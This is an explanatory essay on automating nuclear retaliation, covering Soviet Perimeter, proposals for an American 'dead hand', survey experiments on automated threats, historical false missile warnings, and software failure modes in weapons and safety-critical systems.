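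This purpose also explains why the Soviet Union could keep Perimeter secret, since the system can calm a Soviet leader without the Americans knowing about it. The Americans do have to know about it for it to deter them from trying to kill the leadership, which is why the automatic mode that Soviet officials discussed in the 1980s included a notification.

Besides warning time, Horowitz and colleagues identify fear of a coup as a motive for automation. A government with that fear might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people can control them. Perimeter could serve that purpose in principle, since its rockets bypass the commanders in the field. But there is no sign that Soviet leaders built it for that reason.

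They argue that states will accept risky automation when they doubt they could retaliate without it. The Soviet record only partly supports this. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that knowledgeable Soviet leaders did not believe their missiles and communications could survive an attack and respond effectively. Podvig describes more confidence. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The missiles may have been less vulnerable than the command links, which Perimeter protected.

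The case also shows a limit to the thesis. Akhromeev became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, when Soviet leaders were still very afraid of an American first strike. If Surikov is right, Akhromeev rejected the automatic trigger anyway. Insecurity was enough to make the Soviets build the rockets and sensors, but the generals wanted a person to take the final step.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

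In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, published in War on the Rocks in 2019, the American specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated response of its own. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the argument, hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave so little time that a first strike could cripple the command system before the president responds. An enemy that expects this to work has a reason to strike first, and a system based on artificial intelligence would remove that reason by making retaliation certain.

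Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, publicly rejected the idea within weeks. He strongly supported military AI but made an exception for nuclear command. Even researchers who expect AI to make nuclear deterrence more stable tend to agree. Schwartz and Horowitz quote Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who see many uses for AI but want a human in the loop for any decision on targets or nuclear use.

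Some objections are technical. Schwartz and Horowitz note that engineers don't have much data on nuclear war to train such a system on, and they cite MCAS, Boeing's flight-control software, as automation that failed in service. An enemy might also attack the software. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which many players who found a cyber weakness in an opponent's nuclear command chose to exploit it. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that rule-based systems often perform poorly in situations their designers did not foresee, and that attackers can fool neural networks with specially made data. AI has improved greatly since then, but there is still no record of a real nuclear attack to test it against.

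The proposal also treats two dangers as one. The first is that an attack will kill the president. The United States can prepare for this by ensuring that other commanders survive and have reliable links to its submarines. It could even build a relay like Perimeter's and leave the decision to people. The second danger is that an attack will land before anyone can decide, and only this one is a reason to let a machine decide. Submarines at sea reduce it because they can launch their missiles after the attack lands. Lowther and McGiffin are right that surviving submarines are useless if no order reaches them, but this is a stronger argument for better communications than for an automatic decision.

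American officials have since taken a middle position. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions and keep people in control of them. Under this approach, AI helps analyze warnings and prepare options, in line with earlier pledges by the United States, China, France and Britain to limit its role in nuclear command.

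Such support software can influence a decision without making it. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a Soviet computer program called VRYAN that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Its operators gave it mainly data that confirmed their belief in American aggressiveness, and its biased results contributed to a Soviet alert during a NATO exercise in 1983. Although VRYAN could not launch anything, it could make leaders more willing to believe the next warning.

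In 2020, President Vladimir Putin urged Russian officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control "no matter how modern and advanced" it already was, The Moscow Times (2020) reported. Since 2020, Russia's doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch as grounds for using nuclear weapons. Podvig notes that a 2024 amendment extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. He cautions that the wording may be meant to keep attackers guessing and does not prove that Russia prefers launch on warning. Neither the 2020 provision nor the 2024 amendment lets a computer decide to use nuclear weapons.

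In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council and a former president, reminded Trump in an online post how dangerous the Dead Hand could be. Trump responded by announcing that two nuclear submarines would move to "appropriate regions". The exchange showed that an automated system can be useful as a threat, though it revealed nothing about how Perimeter works.

### Whether automation makes a threat more believable

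A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that handing the launch decision to a computer might have the same effect, and tested this in three survey experiments in Britain.

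All participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, but did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons. The participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether they would support ignoring it. They then read a version in which Putin explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon. In one form of this threat, he would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the NATO action, and Western intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

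The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under human control.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (0.56 points) |
| Opposition to defying the threat | Higher | No significant difference | Higher (0.18 on a seven-point scale) |
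| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (1.61 points) |

The clearest result came from the first experiment, in which participants who read the automated threat thought a nuclear strike more likely than those who read the human one. They were also more likely to strongly oppose defying the threat (20% against 10.9%). But the wording made the contrast between the two threats unusually stark, because it said that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the second experiment because a real system might well let people override it. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference between the two groups' willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant.

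The members of Parliament answered differently. They put the chance of nuclear use at almost the same level under the automated threat (39.1%) and the human one (38.5%), but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. If they did not find that threat more believable, the steering-wheel argument cannot explain why they were more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to the public. The experiment did not test either explanation.

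The finding is also fragile because the study included only 117 politicians. On the seven-point scale, the difference has a p-value of about 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. The study compared three outcomes, and a common correction for multiple comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. The difference on the seven-point scale would not meet that threshold. The nine-point difference, with a p-value of about 0.01, would meet it, but that difference comes from collapsing the same answers into support or no support.

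Whether a threat was explicit mattered more consistently than whether it was automated. In the first experiment, 35% of participants thought nuclear use likely after the vague warning, and 56% did after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. Support for defying Putin fell from 54% to 45%. Explicit threats had a smaller effect on the politicians, whose estimate of the chance of nuclear use rose from 34.3% after the vague warning to 38.5% after an explicit threat that left the decision to Putin. A leader could therefore get much of the effect from an explicit threat without giving a computer any control.

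Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia. They made the public see Russia as more dangerous, favour higher military spending and become less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. Automating the threat did not significantly increase these effects in the first experiment, perhaps because the explicit threat had already pushed opinion close to its limit.

Unlike Perimeter, which would answer a nuclear attack, the system in the scenario would start a nuclear war over a conventional one. The participants also knew for certain that the system was on, whereas a real opponent would have to decide whether to believe it. A state could announce an automatic launch system while secretly leaving the decision to people. This bluff would be safer than a real automatic system, but the more opponents suspect it, the more tempted the state would be to build a system they can verify.

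## How false attack warnings arise and how they were caught

Response software acts on the output of a warning system, and in the American system, the best documented one, false indications were part of the daily routine. After two embarrassing alarms, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted them in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor detections or changes to the sensors. They held another 147 conferences, the ones in Campbell's count, about detections that might have threatened North America, or about two a week. Four alarms went up to a Threat Assessment Conference.

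Campbell counted five of these because he included an alarm on June 6, 1980, as did GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the auditors of the US Congress. Four is probably right, since an internal White House note from that afternoon, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts the June 6 alarm below that level. The totals exclude failures inside the computers. NORAD estimated two or three of those a year, but nobody kept a record before June 1980.

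### Natural signals that looked like missiles

The radar at Thule, Greenland, had been in service for less than a week when the moon rose in front of it on October 5, 1960. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* gives the Thule radars a range of about 2,500 nautical miles, so an echo from a missile within range would return within about 0.03 seconds. An echo from the moon takes about 2.5 seconds. If a computer matches that echo with a more recent pulse, it can place the moon within missile range, at most 1/80 of its true distance.

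The Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere, but Ray does not mention the moon among the requirements. Thule also lacked the tracking radar meant to reduce false alarms and help predict where missiles would land, as construction of that radar began only that month.

Borning writes that the system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty, and Wright (2015) repeats the figure in *The Moon and Nuclear War*. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a declassified history written for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives a much less alarming account. In it, the system mistook radar echoes from the Moon for a possible missile threat but predicted no impact points, and both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command treated the alarm as false. Wainstein and colleagues do not mention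 a bomber alert or say how long the doubt lasted. Engineers later added a filter for such echoes.

Both accounts could be true. A figure of 99.9% would measure how well the echoes fitted the program's model of a missile, and the programmers had not included a model of the moon. The officers could dismiss the alarm because they knew things that were not in the program.

The Soviet alarm of September 26, 1983, which Stanislav Petrov rejected, also came from a newly installed system (IPS, *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe*, 2019). Its satellites watched for the heat of rocket engines over the American missile fields. The computers reported one launch and then four more. The usual explanation is that sunlight had reflected off high clouds at an angle the designers had not expected.

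Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm within minutes, before anyone could prove it was one. Radars on Soviet territory could have detected missiles only later in their flight, and they found none, which confirmed that the alarm was false. No Soviet forces are known to have moved. This account relies largely on the later recollections of Petrov and other officers, whereas the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 are documented in memos written within days.

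### Test data on live screens

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines, because a test scenario had entered the live warning display. The computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Carter in a secret memo, which was filed at the White House with a cover note by Odom (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979).

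Within a minute, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the warning conflicted with the sensor data. The satellites were working normally but showed none of the launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. Both command posts received some of this data directly rather than through NORAD's computers. Brown wrote that officials had conclusively judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD's formal assessment came after eight minutes, and that the test data had been transmitted for only three minutes.

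By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president. Popular accounts describe a larger response. IPS reports that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) also describes missile and bomber alerts. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown's version is more likely to be right because, although he was defending his own department, he was writing in secret to a president who could check.

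The usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, is uncertain. The U.S. Space Force describes a planned software test that used hundreds of artificial launch messages on an offline backup system. How those messages reached the live system is still unclear. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but was refused the funding.

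Brown assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. Four months later, during a test of a new radar site in California, a computer processed a simulated target as real, so test data again appeared to be an attack. NORAD convened a display conference about a minute after the simulation started, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980). The site was not yet in operation, so the false warning could have had few consequences.

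### A faulty chip

In 1980 NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending them messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In May and June a chip in the computer that prepared the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Borning notes that the messages carried none of the standard codes for detecting such errors. The staff at NORAD did not see the false numbers because their own screens got the data by another route and nothing showed them what they were sending out.

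The first burst, on May 28, lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it. The second came in the early hours of June 3.

| Minutes since the first false display | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | Called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| Just under 2 | | Sent bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
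| 6 | Strategic Air Command: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 12 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
| 14 | Pentagon, shortly afterwards: 220 land-based missiles, all of which had "already impacted" | Began a Missile Display Conference |
| 24 | | Raised it to a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 32 | | Ended the conference |
| 33 | | Ended the bomber alert |

Most of these times come from Brown's report to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Borning's figure of 3 minutes and 12 seconds for the same alarm is hard to reconcile with them and may cover only one stage of it. The difference matters because, in Blair's timetable, the first American missile leaves its silo 21 minutes after a false signal enters the chain, and the June 3 alarm took longer than that to close.

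Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the warning data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. Meanwhile, the president's airborne command post had taxied out for take-off, according to a fact sheet passed on by Carter's national security adviser (Brzezinski, 1980). The watch officer held it there once the submarine missiles had vanished from the Pentagon's screens.

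Hart and Goldwater report that the Pentagon's duty officer called the Threat Assessment Conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. This was the procedure for closing the alarm, but a conference at that level also triggered precautions, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off from Hawaii after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming.

NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on June 6 the false attack warning recurred. Programmers had installed a patch to catch a repeat, but it didn't catch this one in time. The bomber crews started their engines again, and their alert lasted 17 minutes.

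At that time, the Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. An officer under such an order works much like an if-then rule in a program. After June, new instructions required the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's message with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

GAO put the price of the chip at 46 cents and the cost of the repairs, including new test facilities, at more than $16 million. The explanation has gaps, because a fault that turns zeros into 2s does not account for the 9,000 missiles that appeared at one command post on May 28 or the 6 that appeared at the Pentagon on June 6. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again, and Carter marked the sentence with an exclamation point.

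According to Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning the president when a third call told him it was a false alarm. Gates links the story to the exercise data of 1979, but it may have happened on June 3, 1980, which also fits the hour and the jump from a few hundred missiles to about two thousand.

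### Real rockets with harmless purposes

Sometimes sensors correctly detect a rocket, but computers miscalculate where it is going. Campbell lists a Soviet test missile in 1973 that a computer projected would land in California. It came down near Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

On October 3, 1979, a radar in Oregon picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a launch and an impact. Colonel Odom took the call at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes left before the reported missile would hit.

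In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) explains that the area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A missile that is still climbing could come down almost anywhere within a wide fan-shaped area, which narrows as the radar collects more positions. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes.

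The best-known case occurred in Russia on January 25, 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. To Russian radar crews, it looked like a missile from a submarine, possibly one meant to blind their radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the crews. The warning went to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The alarm ended after some minutes, when tracking showed the rocket heading away from Russia.

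The open briefcase does not show that anyone believed in the attack, because an attack signal activates the Russian leaders' communications system as a matter of procedure. No public Russian record shows how close Yeltsin came to a decision, if he came close at all.

### What decides how long the doubt lasts

These alarms differ in where the error arose. In November 1979 and June 1980, it came from the computers behind the sensors. Officers could check the warning against the sensors' raw data, which was correct, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes, and they began to doubt the warning almost at once. In 1983 the sensor was at fault. Checking its data again would have shown the same bright spots, and the only independent check was a radar that could not yet have seen anything. When the rocket is real, even a second sensor confirms it, and people have to wait to see its path.

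Direct sensor feeds therefore protect well against computer failures but poorly against natural events mistaken for an attack. The most reassuring official statements concern the two computer failures, so they are less reassuring about false alarms with natural causes. Better hardware would have prevented the alarm of June 1980 but would have done little about other kinds of false alarm.

### How close the alarms came to war

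GAO's auditors wrote in 1981 that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". In testimony four years later, they said American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officials might have launched the bombers or done something more dangerous if a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of the alarms, or if US-Soviet relations had been worse.

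Hart and Goldwater had concluded the opposite, that the United States was "in no way" close to nuclear war in June 1980. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* uses their findings to argue against people who want to scrap land-based missiles because of false alarms. In a 2017 article, the French analyst Bruno Tertrais reviewed the known close calls since 1945 and credited the absence of an accidental war more to prudence and effective safeguards than to luck. Podvig's work on Soviet procedures supports a similar conclusion about 1983. If Soviet leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on their territory before launching, they would not have launched even if they had believed the report of five missiles.

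The sceptics have the better case on the American alarms, all of which stopped at least one level below the president. Borning, a critic of launch on warning, also thought the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles. GAO's phrases are compatible with this, since a diplomatic crisis and a premature take-off both fall far short of a nuclear launch. The 1979 alarm did cause a diplomatic row. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and senior State Department officials quarrelled over how rude the reply should be.

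The good record proves less than it seems to, however. Suppose, generously, that the 147 possible threats of 1979 and 1980 were all equally serious tests of the system. Even then, the absence of a mistaken launch only rules out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a chance above about 2% per alarm:

$$1-0.05^{1/147}\approx 0.02.$$

With about 100 alarms a year, a 2% rate would be catastrophic. Confidence that the true rate is far lower has to come from knowing the procedures, which work differently under stress.

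None of the American alarms described here occurred during a direct military confrontation between the superpowers. The closest case predates the computer networks. On the night of November 5, 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders received four reports: unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and the Soviet fleet on the move. Borning, following the political scientist Paul Bracken, relates that General Andrew Goodpaster feared the reports might trigger NATO's war plan, which at the time was a single massive nuclear attack. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were an escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical failure, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

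Nobody launched anything that night either, but the four errors supported each other, when a second source is supposed to expose errors in the first. The sceptics are probably right about how close the known alarms came to a launch, and Sagan is right that most of them happened at convenient times.

Some responses began while people were still deciding whether the warnings were real. In 1979 fighters took off, and in 1980 bomber crews were starting their engines within two minutes. These actions were reversible, and Hart and Goldwater thought the bomber alert prudent. Response software that tied less reversible actions to the same early signals would have carried those out too.

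### Rare attacks and the threshold for an alarm

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. In an invented example, each suspicious signal the computers assess has a 1 in 10 million chance of coming from a real attack. The system detects 99% of real attacks and raises an alarm for 1 in every 100,000 harmless signals, so about 99% of its alarms are false.

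In a billion assessments there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would catch 99. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore be real about 1% of the time:

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.99\times10^{-7}}{0.99\times10^{-7}+10^{-5}\,(1-10^{-7})}\approx 0.0098.$$

Designers can lower the alarm threshold to miss fewer attacks. Suppose that this raises detection to 99.9% but triggers false alarms for 1 in 10,000 harmless signals. The system now catches about one more attack in every hundred but produces 90,000 more false alarms, and only 0.1% of its alarms are real. Hart and Goldwater called the balance between missed attacks and false alarms "a continuing problem".

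The right threshold depends on what an alarm sets in motion. If $\pi$ is the prior chance of an attack, standard decision theory recommends acting on a signal when

$$\frac{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{attack})}{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{no attack})}>\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{\text{cost of acting on a false alarm}}{\text{cost of missing an attack}}.$$

In the first example, an alarm is 99,000 times more likely under an attack than without one. That easily justifies a conference call, because a needless call does almost no harm compared with a missed attack. If the same alarm triggered a launch, and a mistaken launch were as bad as a missed attack, the ratio would have to be about 10 million, roughly a hundred times higher than it is. So engineers who connect response software to an existing alarm are using a threshold that somebody chose for alerting people.

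If a second, equally accurate sensor whose errors are independent of the first sensor's also raises an alarm, the chance of a real attack rises from 1% to 99.9%. If it raises no alarm, as roughly happened in the American computer failures, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. But if the two sensors share a weakness, so that the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, a second alarm raises the chance only to 2%.

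Fear also changes the result. If officers in a crisis put the prior chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10 million, a single alarm looks 91% likely to be real, and the chance is still 9% after the second sensor stays silent. The officers would be reasoning correctly from that prior, but they cannot use the sensor readings to determine whether the prior itself is sensible.

### Where machine learning could help

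Machine learning, in which a program learns to classify signals from examples, suits part of this problem well. Sensors have recorded many common events such as sunlight on clouds, decaying satellites and meteors, and test launches provide examples of real missiles. Engineers were already using test launches to measure detection in the 1960s. Wainstein and colleagues report that one American radio system detected 198 of 210 Soviet test launches in 1966 and 1967. A modern classifier trained on decades of such data could plausibly have recognised that the 1983 signals were reflections, and it could narrow down a rocket's likely path sooner.

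Sensors have recorded test launches of single missiles, but never a nuclear first strike with hundreds of them. Developers would therefore have to train a classifier on simulated attacks, and it would learn to recognise whatever the simulation's designers imagined. In the false alarm of November 1979, the data on the screens came from a simulated attack. A classifier trained on similar scenarios might have rated that attack very likely to be real.

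Proving that a classifier is good enough is also slow. To show with 95% confidence that it misfires on fewer than 1 in 100,000 difficult harmless signals, testers must run it on about 300,000 such signals without a single mistake. If the difficult signals are the kind that led to routine conferences in 1979 and 1980, which occurred about 2,500 times a year, collecting enough of them would take about 120 years. Raw sensor readings are far more plentiful, but most are easy to classify.

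Software can catch many errors without machine learning. For example, a simple consistency check would flag a display that reports 220 missiles as having already landed when no sensor has detected a launch and nothing has exploded. NORAD's main repairs after June 1980 were similarly simple. It added error-detecting codes, changed the format of the line tests, and installed a monitor that showed its staff what they were transmitting.

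### Alarms that outlast the time available

A false alarm becomes dangerous when people have not resolved it by the time they must decide. If serious alarms arrive at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, and $R$ is the time needed to resolve one and $T$ the time available, the expected number of unresolved alarms a year is

$$U=\lambda\,P(R>T).$$

If there are 10 serious alarms a year, for example, and the time to resolve them follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 minutes, most end quickly and few last long. The number still unresolved after $T$ minutes is then $U=10\,e^{-T/2}$ a year. With 10 minutes available, about 0.07 alarms a year stay unresolved, or one every 15 years. With 5 minutes, about 0.8 a year do, which is twelve times as many.

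The distribution of resolution times matters as much as the mean. Suppose instead that nine of the ten alarms take an average of 1 minute to resolve and the tenth takes an average of 11. The mean is still 2 minutes, but about 0.4 alarms a year last longer than ten minutes and 0.7 last longer than five. The historical cases look more like this second example. Most alarms were resolved quickly, but a few involved a faulty sensor or a real rocket and could be resolved only as fast as the physical events allowed. In this example, extra decision time helps less than a faster way to resolve the few hard cases.

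Leaders can decline to act on an unresolved alarm. If they launch in 1 of every 1,000 such cases, another invented figure, the yearly chance of an accidental war in the simple exponential version is about 0.007% with ten minutes available and 0.08% with five.

Bläsius claims that an event whose probability stays above zero is bound to happen. This is true if the yearly risk is constant, but not if it halves every year. The chance of avoiding war forever is zero if the yearly risks $p_1, p_2, \dots$, each below 1, add up to infinity, and above zero if their sum is finite.

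Some falling risks make war certain eventually without being alarming. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. These risks add up to infinity, so war is certain eventually, but the chance of war would take about $10^{30}$ years to reach one half. Eventual certainty is therefore a poor measure of the danger to anyone alive. The annual risks of 0.007% and 0.08%, if held constant, also both make war certain eventually, but over a century the lower one gives a chance of about 0.7% and the higher one about 8%.

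## Errors in the design and code of response software

A false alarm gives response software a wrong input, but the software can also mishandle a correct input, which even perfect sensors cannot prevent. The requirement may be wrong, so that a program that meets it does something nobody wanted. The code may contain a mistake, so that the program departs from its requirement. Or several parts may each work as designed but produce a dangerous result together.

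### Wrong requirements, coding mistakes and unsafe interactions

The Gemini V space capsule splashed down about 100 miles from its intended landing point in 1965 because, as Borning explains, a programmer had implicitly ignored the Earth's motion around the sun. Because of that motion, the Earth turns about 361 degrees in 24 hours, not 360, and the missing degree equals nearly 70 miles at the equator. The program calculated correctly, but from a wrong description of the Earth's motion. The Thule radar alarm of 1960 came from the same type of error, since the requirements omitted the moon. The problems with Boeing's MCAS were also mostly of this type. Borning considers wrong requirements the most pernicious errors, because checking the code against the requirements cannot reveal them.

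A coding mistake contributed to the deaths of 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in February 1991, when a Patriot missile-defence battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud. The Patriot's computer kept time by counting tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer cut the number off after 24 binary digits. Each count therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours of continuous running, the clock was wrong by

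$$3{,}600{,}000\times 0.000000095\text{ s}\approx 0.34\text{ s}.$$

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the Patriot looked for it in the wrong part of the sky. Jeffrey Ding (2024) writes in *Machine Failing* that specialists had already developed a correction for the error. They gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

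Other coding mistakes stay hidden until a system reaches an unusual place. In February 2007, American F-22 fighters flying from Hawaii to Japan lost their navigation and other computer systems as they crossed the International Date Line. Longitude jumps there from 180 degrees west to 180 degrees east, which never happens on flights over the American mainland. The fighters followed their tankers back to Hawaii.

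Unsafe interactions are harder to find because no single part is at fault. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has studied such interactions for decades, uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019). When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors produced brief false signals, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such a signal meant the spacecraft had landed, so their program shut down the engines while the lander was still in the air, and it crashed.

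Her other example involves Navy aircraft ferrying missiles. One pilot had orders to test the system by aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. The software contained a rule, apparently unknown to everyone involved, that substituted another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. The rule made sense in combat, and the pilot had followed instructions.

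The distinction between the two cases is useful because it affects who can find the error, even though both could be called wrong requirements, since a better requirement would have prevented each accident. A reviewer who read only the specification for the landing legs, or only the one for the engine software, would have found nothing wrong, so somebody had to examine the two together.

Leveson uses an idea from control engineering to explain accidents in which every component works. Any controller, whether a person or a program, needs a model of the thing it controls, such as a record of whether a spacecraft is still flying. If that model no longer matches reality, the controller can issue a dangerous command, and making each component more reliable does not prevent this.

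### How an interceptor could become ready to fire by mistake

In 2005 the US Missile Defense Agency applied Leveson's method of hazard analysis to its missile interceptor system to find ways it might launch by accident. The real design is secret, so the analysts used a fictional system in their published examples. In that system, a fire-control computer sends a "Fire Enable" command, after which the launch station accepts launch orders. The analysts found several ways this command could take effect when there was no threat.

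The computer sends the command that readies the launch station to fire when an operator enters "Weapons Free" and at least one radar track is active. Operators choose the rules for retiring old tracks, for example after a period without radar contact. If they switch off all of these rules, old tracks stay active indefinitely. An operator who then enters "Weapons Free" by accident makes the launch station ready to fire even when there is no target in the sky.

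Another problem arises during routine tests, in which a simulator replaces the interceptor. The launch station reports whether it is connected to simulators or live missiles, but any change reaches the fire-control computer after a short delay. During that delay, the computer could send a test command to a live launch station.

In the remaining example, a stop command fails because it arrives too early. The computer sends "Fire Enable", the supposed threat turns out to be friendly, and the computer sends "Fire Disable" on a different communication channel. If "Fire Enable" is delayed and arrives last, the launch station stays ready to fire.

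None of these errors would launch an interceptor without further mistakes. But the reversed messages show that even if people notice the error, diagnose it and send the stop command before the point of no return, the launch station could still end up enabled. Engineers can prevent this by numbering the commands so that the launch station ignores an old one that arrives late, but they first have to realise that the messages might arrive out of order.

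### Why a backup computer may fail too

Engineers protect against hardware failures by installing spare copies, which rarely break at the same moment. Spare copies do not protect against software errors, because identical programs that receive the same input produce the same error. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent components fail or give wrong results at once.

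*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes several examples of such failures. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, carried two navigation units with identical software. A number grew too large for the program and the active unit shut down, but the backup had already shut down for the same reason, and the rocket was lost. In June 2020, all three primary flight-control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei. The crew lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, braked by hand, and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The same software had been used on more than 8.7 million flights without a recorded failure of this kind.

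Redundancy can also create errors that a single computer would not have. The first Space Shuttle had four main computers running the same software and a fifth running a different program. According to Borning, a fix for an earlier timing error created a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would start up out of step with each other. This happened on the launch pad and delayed the first flight.

A more ambitious approach is N-version programming. Separate teams write the same program without consulting each other, and the system goes with the majority. If each version fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs and the failures are independent, at least two of three versions fail together with probability

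$$3p^2-2p^3.$$

If three versions of a program each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, a majority vote among them would fail about three times in a trillion. The benefit depends on that independence, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in the mid-1980s. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, they had 27 students at two universities each write a program that takes radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more.

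The programs were individually reliable, and six of them never failed. But different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent. The average version failed on 700 inputs per million. If the versions had been equally reliable and failed independently, three of them voting would have failed on about 1.5 inputs per million. The actual average was about 40 per million, much better than a single version but more than 25 times the rate expected under independence.

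Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that its student programmers had worked casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Their own six-version experiment found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

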